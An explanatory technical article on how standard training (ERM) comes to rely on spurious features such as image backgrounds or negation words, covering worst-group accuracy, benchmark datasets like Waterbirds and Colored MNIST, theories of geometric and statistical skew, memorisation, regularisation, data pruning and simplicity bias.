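# How standard training learns spurious features, and whether diversity in training reduces reliance on them

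## What is a spurious feature, and how is reliance on it measured?

A spurious feature is a property of an input that predicts the correct label in a machine-learning model's training data but does not predict it reliably in the data the model is later used on. A standard example is a classifier trained to distinguish photographs of cows from those of camels. Most pictures of cows show green pasture and most pictures of camels show desert, so a model can classify most of them correctly by separating green landscapes from beige ones. Such a model will misclassify a cow on a beach. Researchers have documented such failures in photographs, medical images and text.

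Most classifiers come out of one procedure, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is what people usually mean by standard training. It starts from $n$ training examples, each an input $x_i$ with its label $y_i$, and a family $\Theta$ of possible models, where $\theta$ stands for one setting of the model's parameters. A loss $\ell$ grows as the model's prediction gets worse. ERM picks the model with the lowest average loss:

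$$\hat{\theta}_{\mathrm{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta \in \Theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Gradient descent searches for a neural network's parameters in many small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss. Every example has the same weight, $1/n$, so mistakes on a rare kind of example barely change the average. The formula does not specify which properties of $x$ the model should use.

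A feature is any property of the input that a model can extract and use to predict the label, such as the outline of an animal, the colour of the ground, or a word in a sentence. A model relies on a feature if changing only that feature changes its predictions.

### Spurious relative to what?

Test data from the distribution that produced the training set is in-distribution. Data from any other distribution is out-of-distribution (OOD), and the change from one to the other is a distribution shift. Whether a feature counts as spurious depends on which shifts one has in mind. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, build this into their definition. They start from a stated set $\mathbb{D}$ of data distributions and take the classifier whose error is lowest in the worst of them:

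$$h^* = \arg\min_{h} \max_{D \in \mathbb{D}} L_D(h)$$

Here $L_D(h)$ is the error rate of classifier $h$ on distribution $D$. The features that $h^*$ uses are the core features (Nagarajan and colleagues call them "invariant"), and the rest are spurious. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on $\mathbb{D}$. If the classifier will only process photographs from the same farms and deserts as the training pictures, the landscape is a legitimate cue. It becomes spurious once $\mathbb{D}$ includes a distribution with cows on sand.

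*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives a numerical example. A cause $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$. The target $Y$ equals $X_1$ plus noise, also of variance $\sigma^2$, and its effect $X_2$ equals $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. The data come from several environments, meaning separately collected datasets, which differ in $\sigma^2$. The best coefficient for predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ alone is 1 in every environment, while the best coefficient for $X_2$ alone is $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + \tfrac{1}{2})$, which changes with the environment. Given both inputs, least squares assigns $X_1$ the weight $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $X_2$ the weight $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. At $\sigma^2 = 10$ these are about 0.09 and 0.91, because $X_2$ predicts $Y$ with less noise than $X_1$ does in training. If something else sets $X_2$ to an arbitrarily large value in a new environment, the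 prediction error can be arbitrarily large.

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) instead calls a feature spurious if it predicts the label without a causal relation to it. This causal definition usually agrees with the one based on shifts. They differ when a causally irrelevant feature predicts the label everywhere, since that feature would be spurious in the causal sense but harmless in practice. The definition based on shifts is easier to test because it refers only to accuracy under stated conditions.

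### Broken correlations and new inputs

A shift can break a correlation that held in training, or it can bring in inputs of a kind the training set never contained. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, name these correlation shift and diversity shift, and give a measure of each. Let $z$ be a feature that does not determine the label, with density $p(z)$ in training and $q(z)$ at test. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the values of $z$ that occur in only one of the two datasets and $\mathcal{T}$ the values that occur in both. Then

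$$D_{\mathrm{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z) - q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\mathrm{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)} \sum_{y} |p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)|\,dz$$

The diversity measure captures how much of the data has values of $z$ that the other dataset lacks. The correlation measure adds up how much the probability of each label given $z$ differs between the datasets, and the square root gives little weight to values that are rare in either one. Both measures lie between 0 and 1. Suppose half the training photographs show grass and half show sand, and the landscape matches the animal 95% of the time. A test set with the same even split of landscapes, but where the landscape matches the animal only 50% of the time, has $D_{\mathrm{div}} = 0$ and $D_{\mathrm{cor}} = 0.45$. A test set shot entirely in snow has $D_{\mathrm{div}} = 1$ and $D_{\mathrm{cor}} = 0$.

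Most of the OOD datasets that Ye and colleagues measured show mainly diversity shift or mainly correlation shift. People can hardly tell ImageNet-V2 from ImageNet, the test set whose photographs it was made to match, yet the estimate showed a non-trivial correlation shift between them. The distinction also matters for judging remedies, because most of the specialised training methods in their comparison beat ERM on at most one of the two kinds of shift. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026), which deals with tabular data, restates the distinction in terms of how the data arise. Under diversity shift, the process that generates the labels is unchanged and only the region of inputs is new. The paper also points out that a broken correlation is much harder to picture in a table than in an image.

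The harm from relying on a spurious feature is most obvious under correlation shift, where the feature now indicates the wrong answer. Relying on it can also hurt under diversity shift, when the feature is missing.

### Cases from photographs, X-rays and text

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) shows that the cow example occurs in practice. A recognition system detected and classified cows correctly on Alpine pasture, but missed them or classified them poorly when they were photographed with a beach, waves or a boat. The paper's own dataset comes from twenty camera traps, which are heat- or motion-triggered cameras that stay at one spot. The background therefore hardly changes within a location but differs between locations.

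The best-known case in medicine is pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which doctors commonly treat by inserting a tube called a chest drain. For *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues had a radiologist review the errors of a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Many of the cases it missed had no drain. The network's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one (0.5 is chance), was 0.87 overall, 0.94 on pneumothorax cases with a drain and 0.77 on those without. Since 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients doctors had already treated, even though an untreated pneumothorax can kill. Reliance on drains can also create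 a performance gap between men and women, because drains are not equally common in the two groups. In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), a significant gap between male and female patients in pneumothorax detection was no longer significant in data balanced for drains.

The textual example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In MultiNLI, a large crowdsourced dataset for this task, negation words are especially common in contradictions. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports that the odds that a pair is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears as when it does not. Ravuru and Srivastava stress that this number describes the dataset and does not show whether any model uses the word. To test whether models use such cues, they had a language model make small edits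 that removed a suspected cue while keeping the relation between the sentences, then compared the classifier's predictions before and after. Of ten suspected cues, nine affected BERT and six affected RoBERTa, two widely used language models. RoBERTa was unaffected by contradiction cues that BERT used, although both had trained on the same dataset.

### Groups and worst-group accuracy

The most common measure of reliance is worst-group accuracy, which doesn't require editing inputs. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide a dataset into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, and report accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

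The Waterbirds dataset, for example, combines birds cut out of photographs in the CUB dataset with backgrounds from the Places dataset: ocean or lake for water, and bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. The label is "waterbird" or "landbird". In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background and 5% on the other one. A feature's predictivity is how often it indicates the correct label in training, so the background has a predictivity of 95%. The two groups in which background and label agree are the majority groups, and the two in which they disagree are the minority groups. One imaginary classifier could use only the background, while another could ignore the background and recognise any bird correctly 95% of the time.

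| Group | Training images | Background only | Bird only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 100% | 95% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 0% | 95% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 0% | 95% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 100% | 95% |
| Average over all images | 4,795 | 95% | 95% |
| Worst group | | 0% | 95% |

Average accuracy cannot separate the two, because it weights each group by its size. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the images, so a model that misclassifies all of them loses only 1.2 points. Real networks fall between these extremes. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, by ERM, and it reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. On MultiNLI, where six groups combine three labels with the presence or absence of a negation word, a BERT model reached 82.5% on average and 65.7% on its worst group.

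Worst-group accuracy is a limited measure of reliance. It requires someone to have already identified the spurious feature and marked which test examples have it. A low score can also have causes other than reliance. The Waterbirds network classified all its training images correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but failed on many new images of waterbirds on land. Part of that shortfall may be due to the difficulty of generalising from only 56 images. A low score also does not show what the network has learned internally. Researchers study this with last-layer retraining, which keeps the network's internal features and refits only its final linear layer.

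A more direct check is to scramble the feature. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) replace one feature in each test example with the same feature from another random example, which breaks its link to the label. If accuracy on a balanced two-class task falls to 50%, the model depended on that feature, and if accuracy hardly changes, the model ignores it.

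### Why an ordinary test set misses the problem

Developers normally shuffle their data and set part of it aside for testing. The test set then contains the same correlations as the training set, in the same proportions, so a classifier that uses only the background scores 95% on both. Arjovsky and colleagues note that MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, was shuffled in this way. The digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST mixed them so that the training and test sets would resemble each other. That mixing discards the information about which patterns stay stable from one source to the next.

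Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, show how large the resulting error can be. They pooled chest X-rays from two hospital systems, one where 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia and one where 1.2% did. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on the pooled data scored 0.931 on held-out images from the same two systems and 0.815 on images from a third. When tested within each of the two original systems separately, the same network scored only 0.805 and 0.733. Much of the pooled score therefore came from telling the hospitals apart, which another network could do from the image in more than 99.9% of cases. Zech and colleagues caution that they could not rule out other differences between the sites. Models for detecting COVID-19 from chest X-rays did worse. *AI for radiographic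 COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that they lost half of their predictive performance on images from new hospital systems.

Average accuracy is no more reliable for newer models. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes collapses in accuracy on particular diagnostic findings in models that take both images and text.

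Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds test set with half of each kind of bird on land and half on water, which gives enough minority examples for a stable estimate of accuracy on them. To report average accuracy, they weight each group's accuracy by the group's size in the training set.

### Three more standard datasets

In the version of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, that Sagawa and colleagues use, the label is hair colour, blond or dark, and the spurious feature is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, and 94% of the images labelled "blond" show women. The correlation is more lopsided than in Waterbirds, because dark-haired people divide about evenly between men and women. About 24% of the women are blond, compared with 2% of the men, so being female is weak evidence for blond hair, while being male is strong evidence against it. Predicting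 "blond" for every woman and "dark" for every man would get only 55% of the training images right. Gender therefore helps a model mainly to rule out "blond" for men, and ERM reached 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% on the worst group, blond men. Because these are real photographs, more images of blond men can't be made by cutting and pasting, as was done for Waterbirds.

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST so that the spurious feature predicts the label better than the core feature does in the training data. They labelled the digits 0–4 as 0 and 5–9 as 1, then flipped each label with probability 0.25, so a classifier that relies only on the digit's shape can score at most about 75%. They coloured each digit red or green so that the colour matched the final label in 80% of examples in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. A network trained by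 ERM scored 87.4% in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment, well below chance. The same kind of network, given grey digits, scored 73.5% in the training environments and 73.0% in the test environment.

Shah and colleagues designed MNIST-CIFAR, a dataset of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image stacks a handwritten digit on a small photograph from the CIFAR-10 collection. One class pairs the digit zero with a car, and the other pairs the digit one with a truck, so both the digit and the photograph predict the label almost perfectly. A network called GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone, so they can be learned without the digits. A feature here becomes spurious only when someone specifies a shift that breaks its link to the label. The two features differ in availability, meaning how easily a model can extract a feature from the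 input, regardless of how well it predicts the label. The scrambling test showed that the trained networks used only the digits. This is a case of simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient-trained networks to fit simple functions of the input first, or to fit only those.

### Three things that "diversity" can mean

Diversity in training is a common suggestion for reducing reliance on spurious features, and it can mean three different interventions. All three differ from diversity shift, which is a property of the test data.

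Collecting more varied data, such as photographs of cows on beaches and camels on grass or X-rays from more hospitals, changes the examples that go into the average loss. This weakens a spurious correlation only if the cue varies independently of the label in the new examples. Adding a thousand more photographs of cows in pastures makes the dataset larger but doesn't weaken the correlation between cows and pastures.

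Data augmentation creates variety from existing examples. It replaces each input $x_i$ with altered copies, perhaps cropped, recoloured or pasted on to another background, and each copy keeps the label $y_i$. The method takes few resources, but the user has to choose alterations that leave the label true. For example, random recolouring would remove the spurious colour cue in Colored MNIST, but it would make the labels unreliable in CelebA's hair-colour task.

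The remaining approach trains several models and can leave the data unchanged. Developers can average the models' predictions (output averaging, the ordinary ensemble), average their parameters into a single model (weight averaging), or use a diversification method, which trains the models to fit the same labels while pushing them towards different features. If ten networks all rely on the landscape, they will all misclassify the same pictures of cows, so how much these methods help depends on how much the models' mistakes differ.

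## Why does standard training use a spurious feature when the core feature is enough?

The least-squares example from Arjovsky and colleagues illustrates the simplest reason for a model to use a spurious feature: the core feature is noisy, so the spurious one adds information. Nagarajan and colleagues give a version for classification. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the core feature is $y$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma_{\text{core}}^2$, and the spurious feature is, in training, $y$ plus separate noise of variance $\sigma_{\text{sp}}^2$. The most accurate classifier on the training distribution weights each input by the inverse of its noise variance:

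$$\hat{y} = \text{sign}\left(\frac{x_{\text{core}}}{\sigma_{\text{core}}^2} + \frac{x_{\text{sp}}}{\sigma_{\text{sp}}^2}\right)$$

With $\sigma_{\text{core}} = 1$ and $\sigma_{\text{sp}} = 2$, the core feature alone gives 84% accuracy on the training distribution and adding the spurious feature raises it to 87%, so ERM uses both. If a shift reverses the relation between the spurious feature and the label, the combined classifier's accuracy drops to 75%. Colored MNIST, with its flipped labels, is another case where the spurious feature improves accuracy on the training distribution.

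The explanation stops working as the noise in the core feature goes to zero, because the core term dominates the sum and the best classifier ignores the spurious feature. But networks trained by ERM also fail on Waterbirds, where the bird itself determines the label.

### A task on which ERM should succeed

To isolate the cause, Nagarajan and colleagues designed "easy-to-learn" tasks without the known difficulties. The core feature predicts the label perfectly and has the same distribution in training and at test. The spurious feature takes only two values in training, is independent of the core feature among examples with the same label, and is a separate input. In the linear version, a linear boundary in the core feature separates the classes, so simplicity bias can't be the explanation either.

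ERM fails even when the core feature is enough to separate the classes. In one experiment, researchers trained max-margin classifiers to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They passed each image through a fixed random layer of 50,000 units, which made the classes linearly separable, and appended one number, $+B$ or $-B$, to represent a background colour. They varied the strength of the correlation between colour and label in training, then reversed the correlation at test time. Test accuracy fell as the training correlation grew stronger.

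A linear classifier computes a score $h(x) = w \cdot x + b$, and its margin on an example is $y\,h(x)$, which is positive when the prediction is correct. The max-margin classifier has the smallest weight norm $\|w\|$ of all linear classifiers with a margin of at least 1 on every training example. It matters because gradient descent on the usual classification losses converges to the direction of its weights if training runs long enough on separable data.

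It is surprising that this classifier uses the colour, as the smallest version of the task shows. Let the core feature be exactly $y$, and let the spurious feature be $yB$ with probability $p$ and $-yB$ otherwise. The data then consist of four points, like cows and camels on grass and on sand. A margin of 1 on all four requires

$$w_{\text{core}} + B w_{\text{sp}} \ge 1 \quad \text{and} \quad w_{\text{core}} - B w_{\text{sp}} \ge 1.$$

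The smallest weights that satisfy both constraints are $w_{\text{core}} = 1$ and $w_{\text{sp}} = 0$, however strong the correlation is. So a max-margin classifier ignores the background on the four points, but it uses the background on the digits.

### Geometric skew: fewer points need smaller weights

Unlike the four points, real images of the same class differ from one another. When Nagarajan and colleagues fitted max-margin classifiers to the core features of MNIST and CIFAR-10, the weight norm grew with the number of training examples. They treat this growth as an empirical observation and suspect it happens because larger samples contain more rare and difficult examples.

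Let $w_{\text{all}}$ be the smallest core-only weight vector with a margin of at least 1 on every training example, and $w_{\text{min}}$ the smallest one with that margin on the minority examples. The minority is small, so $\|w_{\text{min}}\|$ is much smaller than $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$. This gap is the geometric skew, and it makes a cheaper solution possible:

1. Set the spurious weight to $1/B$. Every majority example now has a margin of 1 from the spurious feature alone.
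2. The same weight gives every minority example a margin of $-1$, so the core weights must add 2 there. The vector $2w_{\text{min}}$ does that.
3. The squared norm of the whole solution is $4\|w_{\text{min}}\|^2 + 1/B^2$, compared with $\|w_{\text{all}}\|^2$ for the core-only solution.

If $B = 1$, $\|w_{\text{all}}\| = 10$ and $\|w_{\text{min}}\| = 2$, this gives 17 instead of 100. Strictly, the core weights in the second step must also keep the majority examples on the correct side of the boundary, but in the experiments this hardly changed the norm.

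Write $\kappa$ for the ratio $\|w_{\text{min}}\| / \|w_{\text{all}}\|$. For $B = 1$, the simplified form of the theorem bounds the spurious weight of the max-margin classifier on both sides:

$$1 - 2\sqrt{\kappa} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\kappa} - 1$$

The lower bound assumes that fitting the minority takes less than about half the norm that fitting the majority takes, and that the spurious feature is not tiny. The upper bound assumes only that the minority is no harder to fit than the majority. As the correlation approaches 1, the minority shrinks to nothing, $\kappa$ goes to 0 and the spurious weight must rise to about 1. Reversing the spurious feature then lowers a margin by 2, which turns a margin of 1 into $-1$. With no correlation, the two groups are equally large, $\kappa$ is close to 1 and the upper bound forces the weight towards 0. Between these extremes, the bounds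 are loose. At $\kappa = 0.2$, they allow any spurious weight from 0.11 to 4.

The same failure occurs in a small table of health data, where the task is to predict a person's obesity class from height, weight, habits and similar columns. A max-margin classifier trained on the original data classified every test example correctly and gave almost no weight to whether the person used public transport. A new classifier was then trained on a biased sample in which public transport use matched the label for 581 people and contradicted it for 10. It scored 99.5% on test cases where public transport use matched the label and 57.2% where it didn't.

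The theorem covers only linear classifiers. Nagarajan and colleagues extend the argument to neural networks by analogy, since the distance between a network's initial and trained weights also tends to grow with the number of examples to fit. One of their network experiments shows that checking which cues correlate with the label can miss a shortcut. They tinted almost all of 18,000 cat and dog photographs blue and about 20 green, regardless of the animal, so colour did not correlate with the label. A ResNet's accuracy still fell by 20 points or more when every test image was green. Subtracting the green channel from the blue one gives a picture of the animal in blue images but its negative in green ones, so a network that uses this difference to identify the animal makes mistakes on green images. The drop in accuracy was smaller when 10% of the training images were green.

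### Statistical skew: gradient descent corrects itself slowly

The four-point dataset has no geometric skew, and gradient descent would eventually reach a classifier that ignores the background, but training stops long before that. Suppose $p = 0.9$ and $B = 1$, both weights start at zero, and the loss is exponential, $e^{-y h(x)}$. Every example starts with the same loss, so the first gradient step is proportional to the average of $y x$. The core feature always agrees with the label, so it contributes 1. The spurious feature agrees in 90% of examples and disagrees in 10%, so it contributes $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, or $2p - 1$ for general $p$. The first step therefore moves the core weight by 1 and the spurious weight by 0.8, in units of the learning rate.

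For very small steps Nagarajan and colleagues solve the rest of the training exactly. After time $t$,

$$w_{\text{core}} + w_{\text{sp}} = \ln(1 + 2pt), \qquad w_{\text{core}} - w_{\text{sp}} = \ln(1 + 2(1-p)t).$$

For $p = 0.9$ this gives the following weights.

| Training time $t$ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Spurious ÷ core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
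| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

The spurious weight levels off at $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and never decreases. Its influence fades only because the core weight keeps growing, and that growth is logarithmic because the gradient shrinks along with the loss. Training a thousand times longer, from $t = 1{,}000$ to $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, only halves the ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight.

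This classifier gets all four training points right throughout training. It fails when a misleading spurious feature is stronger at test than in training. At $t = 100$, for example, a spurious value four times its training size outweighs the core feature. The general theorem, also for linear classifiers, covers any easy-to-learn dataset in which the majority and the minority have the same distribution of core features. The influence of the spurious feature relative to the core feature decays like $1/\ln t$ times a factor that is zero at $p = 0.5$ and grows with the correlation.

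Ordinary data have both skews, so testing for the statistical skew alone in neural networks requires a special dataset. Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each of 30,000 MNIST digits, one with a spurious channel that agreed with the label and one with a channel that disagreed. These 60,000 images were the control set. For the comparison set, they duplicated the agreeing images until they outnumbered the others ten to one, for 330,000 images in all. Duplicates add no new points, so the margin requirements and the max-margin solution stay the same. Any extra reliance on the spurious channel must therefore come from how often each kind of example appears during gradient descent.

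When the researchers changed the strength of the spurious channel and its correlation with the label, the network trained on the duplicated set lost more accuracy than the one trained on the balanced control set. A ResNet on CIFAR-10 images with coloured lines gave the same result. But on CIFAR-10 even the control network was not fully robust, and the researchers suspect further causes specific to neural networks.

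The two skews need different remedies. Sampling minority examples more often cancels the statistical skew but does not change the geometric skew, for the same reason that duplicating examples does not.

### Large models can memorise the minority

Earlier work had found that reweighting can fail. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) gave each group the same total weight in the loss and varied the size of the model. On CelebA, the narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of test examples in its worst group, while networks wide enough to fit every training example misclassified more than 60%. On Waterbirds, they trained a linear classifier on random combinations of a fixed network's features. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with 90 combinations. Among models large enough to fit the training set perfectly,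 the lowest was 42.4%. Average error, by contrast, improved with size.

This paper's finding that bigger models rely more on spurious features applies to training with reweighted groups, though people sometimes cite it without that condition. Under plain ERM, worst-group error was high at every size.

Sagawa and colleagues explain the pattern by memorisation, where a model fits a training example using details that are peculiar to that example and don't help it predict new ones. A small model can't memorise much, so it has to use the core feature when minority errors are penalised heavily. A large model can use the spurious feature for the majority and memorise the minority examples.

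The proof uses a linear model whose input has a noisy core feature, a cleaner spurious feature and many coordinates of pure noise. With enough such coordinates, the noise in one example is almost perpendicular to the noise in any other, so the model can memorise an example by putting weight along its noise, with little effect on its other predictions. A classifier that uses the spurious feature must memorise the minority examples, which requires a squared norm proportional to their number, $n_{\text{min}}$. A classifier that uses the core feature must memorise every example where that feature is misleading, which requires a squared norm proportional to $n$, the size of the whole training set. If at most one example in 2,001 belongs to the minority and the spurious feature is clean enough, the max-margin classifier, which minimises this norm, gets at least two thirds of its worst group wrong.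 Without the noise coordinates, the reweighted classifier can have a worst-group error below a quarter. The theorem depends on a noisy core feature, so unlike the geometric skew, it does not explain failure on tasks where that feature predicts the label perfectly.

Group weights don't affect the final classifier, because a classifier that fits every example converges to the max-margin solution whatever the weights. Discarding majority examples, by contrast, removes the requirement to classify those examples with a margin. Sagawa and colleagues cut CelebA down to 3.4% of its training images so that all groups were the same size. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the images, at about the same average error.

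*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) tracks training in a small classification problem. When inputs contain no example-specific detail, standard training (ERM) first fits the majority using the spurious feature. The remaining errors on the minority then push the decision boundary towards the core feature, and the model becomes accurate on new minority examples. When inputs do contain such detail, the model memorises the minority examples instead, which removes the errors that would have moved the boundary.

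### Label noise narrows the gap

Wrong labels add to what a model must memorise, whichever feature it uses. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, work out the consequence for linear models with more parameters than examples. Suppose the spurious feature agrees with the true label in a fraction $\gamma$ of $n$ examples, and random noise then flips a fraction $\eta$ of the labels. A classifier based on a perfect core feature must memorise the $n\eta$ flipped examples. One based on the spurious feature must memorise every example on which that feature contradicts the recorded label. The difference between the two comes to

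$$n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta).$$

With $n = 1{,}000$ examples and $\gamma = 0.99$, the spurious classifier has to memorise 10 examples and the core classifier none. If noise flips 20% of the labels, the counts become 206 and 200. The core feature's advantage falls from 10 examples to 6, so a spurious feature that needs smaller weights can more easily offset it. In Qiao and Low's simulation with these values of $n$ and $\gamma$, a linear model trained on clean labels was almost perfect on new minority examples, but its error on them rose steadily as label noise increased. More training data reduced the error again, as expected from the factor $n$.

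The effect was hard to find outside the simulation. Some specialised training methods resist label noise in theory, but they did not clearly beat ERM when Qiao and Low added noise to real benchmarks. Qiao and Low conjecture that this failure of ERM is less pronounced in practice.

### Regularisation can create reliance

A common response to memorisation is to penalise large weights. Sagawa and colleagues found that, with reweighted groups, a stronger penalty improved the worst-group error of their large models. The penalty affects plain ERM differently, at least in linear regression. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study ridge regression, which adds $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$ to the average squared error. The target depends only on the core feature, which is correlated with the spurious one. They measure reliance on the spurious feature by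 replacing each input's core feature with an unrelated one and computing the covariance between the model's output and the original label.

With no penalty and enough data to determine the weights, this covariance is zero on average. Least squares recovers the true weights, which are zero for the spurious feature, plus an error due to label noise that averages out. A penalty changes this, because two moderate weights on correlated inputs have a smaller squared norm than one large weight. Two inputs of variance 1 and correlation 0.9 are enough to see it. With unlimited data and a true core weight of 1, ridge regression gives:

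| Penalty $\lambda$ | Core weight | Spurious weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

As the penalty $\lambda$ grows, the spurious weight rises and then falls. The fall doesn't indicate robustness, because the model's whole output is shrinking towards zero by then. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, with enough data and uncorrelated core inputs of equal variance, the penalty that gives the lowest in-distribution test loss lies in the range where the spurious weight is still rising. A developer who tunes $\lambda$ on ordinary held-out data will therefore choose a model that uses the spurious feature.

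Removing the penalty does not solve the problem for large models. Bombari and Mondelli analyse a random-features model, a two-layer network with a fixed random first layer, and show that when it has far more parameters than examples its predictions match those of linear regression with a penalty of

$$\tilde{\lambda} = \frac{2d}{\mu_1^2}\left(\frac{\tilde{\mu}^2}{n} + \frac{\lambda}{p}\right).$$

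Here $d$ is the dimension of the core feature and also of the spurious one, $n$ is the number of examples and $p$ is the number of parameters. The constants $\mu_1^2$ and $\tilde{\mu}^2$ measure the linear and non-linear parts of the activation function. The first term remains even at $\lambda = 0$, so the non-linearity itself acts as a penalty. In simulations without any explicit penalty, a model with the common tanh activation relied on the spurious feature, and one with a nearly linear activation hardly did. The theorems cover only linear regression and random features, but ordinary two-layer networks trained on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks also still relied on the spurious feature as the penalty went to zero, consistent with the theory.

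### A few hard examples can cause most of the reliance

Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, found large differences among majority examples, which the arguments so far treat as interchangeable. They ranked CIFAR-10 images by a network's error early in training, as a measure of how hard the core feature is to learn in each image. Then they drew a line through 100 images of one class, 0.2% of the training set, and trained a new network. At test time, they drew the same line on every image of another class and counted how many the network assigned to the first class.

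The network made almost no such mistakes when the line was on the 100 easiest images, but misclassified nearly the whole class when the line was on the 100 hardest. In the easy case, the network learned to use the line during the first epochs but stopped relying on it as training continued, plausibly because an image already classified well by its core feature produces little gradient, while a hard image continues to produce gradient toward any cue that lowers its loss. The geometric argument supports the same explanation if hard examples are what put the core-only solution at a disadvantage.

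The result also holds for photographs. In a version of CelebA where the task was to predict gender, 10% of the men and none of the women in the training set wore glasses. Leaving out the hardest tenth of the men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses, whereas leaving out up to 97% of these men, starting with the easiest, did not improve it.

As a remedy, Mulchandani and Kim prune the hardest examples of each class before training, which requires no knowledge of the spurious feature. This works only when the spurious feature is fairly weak. A strong one makes the examples that contain it easy, so the hardest examples are mostly those without it, and pruning would remove these minority examples. On Waterbirds and MultiNLI they therefore used group labels to decide where to prune. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.8% under ERM to 90.9%, while average accuracy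 fell from 98.1% to 92.5%. They also balanced the two classes on Waterbirds, so pruning may not account for the whole gain. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy rose from 65.9% to 75.9%.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026) confirm that standard difficulty scores largely track the spurious feature, in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*. Their method scores the difficulty of core and spurious features separately and needs no group labels. Training with ERM on the examples it selects, sometimes only 10% of the data, outperformed leading debiasing methods.

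Examples with a spurious pattern have to be removed before training. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022), researchers deleted these examples after a network had learned the pattern, then trained it on the rest for another 70 epochs, the same number as in the original training. On all three datasets, the network relied on the pattern about as much as before.

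## Why are some features learned before others?

The explanations so far depend on noise in the core feature or on minority examples that a network has to fit. MNIST-CIFAR has no minority examples, yet networks trained on its pairs of digits and photographs use only the digits. Shah and colleagues studied this preference with artificial datasets in which they could state exactly how simple each feature is.

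"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" measures a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. On a "linear" coordinate, one class lies between 0.1 and 1 and the other between −1 and −0.1, so a single threshold separates them. On a "5-slab" coordinate, the classes alternate over five intervals, so separating them takes four thresholds. In one dataset, one coordinate is linear and the other 49 are 5-slab, and each of the 50 predicts the label perfectly by itself.

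Scrambling the linear coordinate reduced the trained networks' accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the slab coordinates at once changed neither their accuracy nor the confidence of their predictions. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and for a wide network even with 249 slab coordinates. Networks trained on the same number of examples without the linear coordinate used the slabs and reached 100% accuracy, so the slabs were not too hard to learn.

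The preference persists even when the simple feature is less predictive. In another dataset, noise limited the linear coordinate to 95% accuracy, while each slab coordinate, this time with seven intervals, still predicted the label perfectly. The networks still relied only on the linear coordinate and scored about 95% on test data from the training distribution. Simplicity bias therefore lowered accuracy even without a distribution shift, and tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help.

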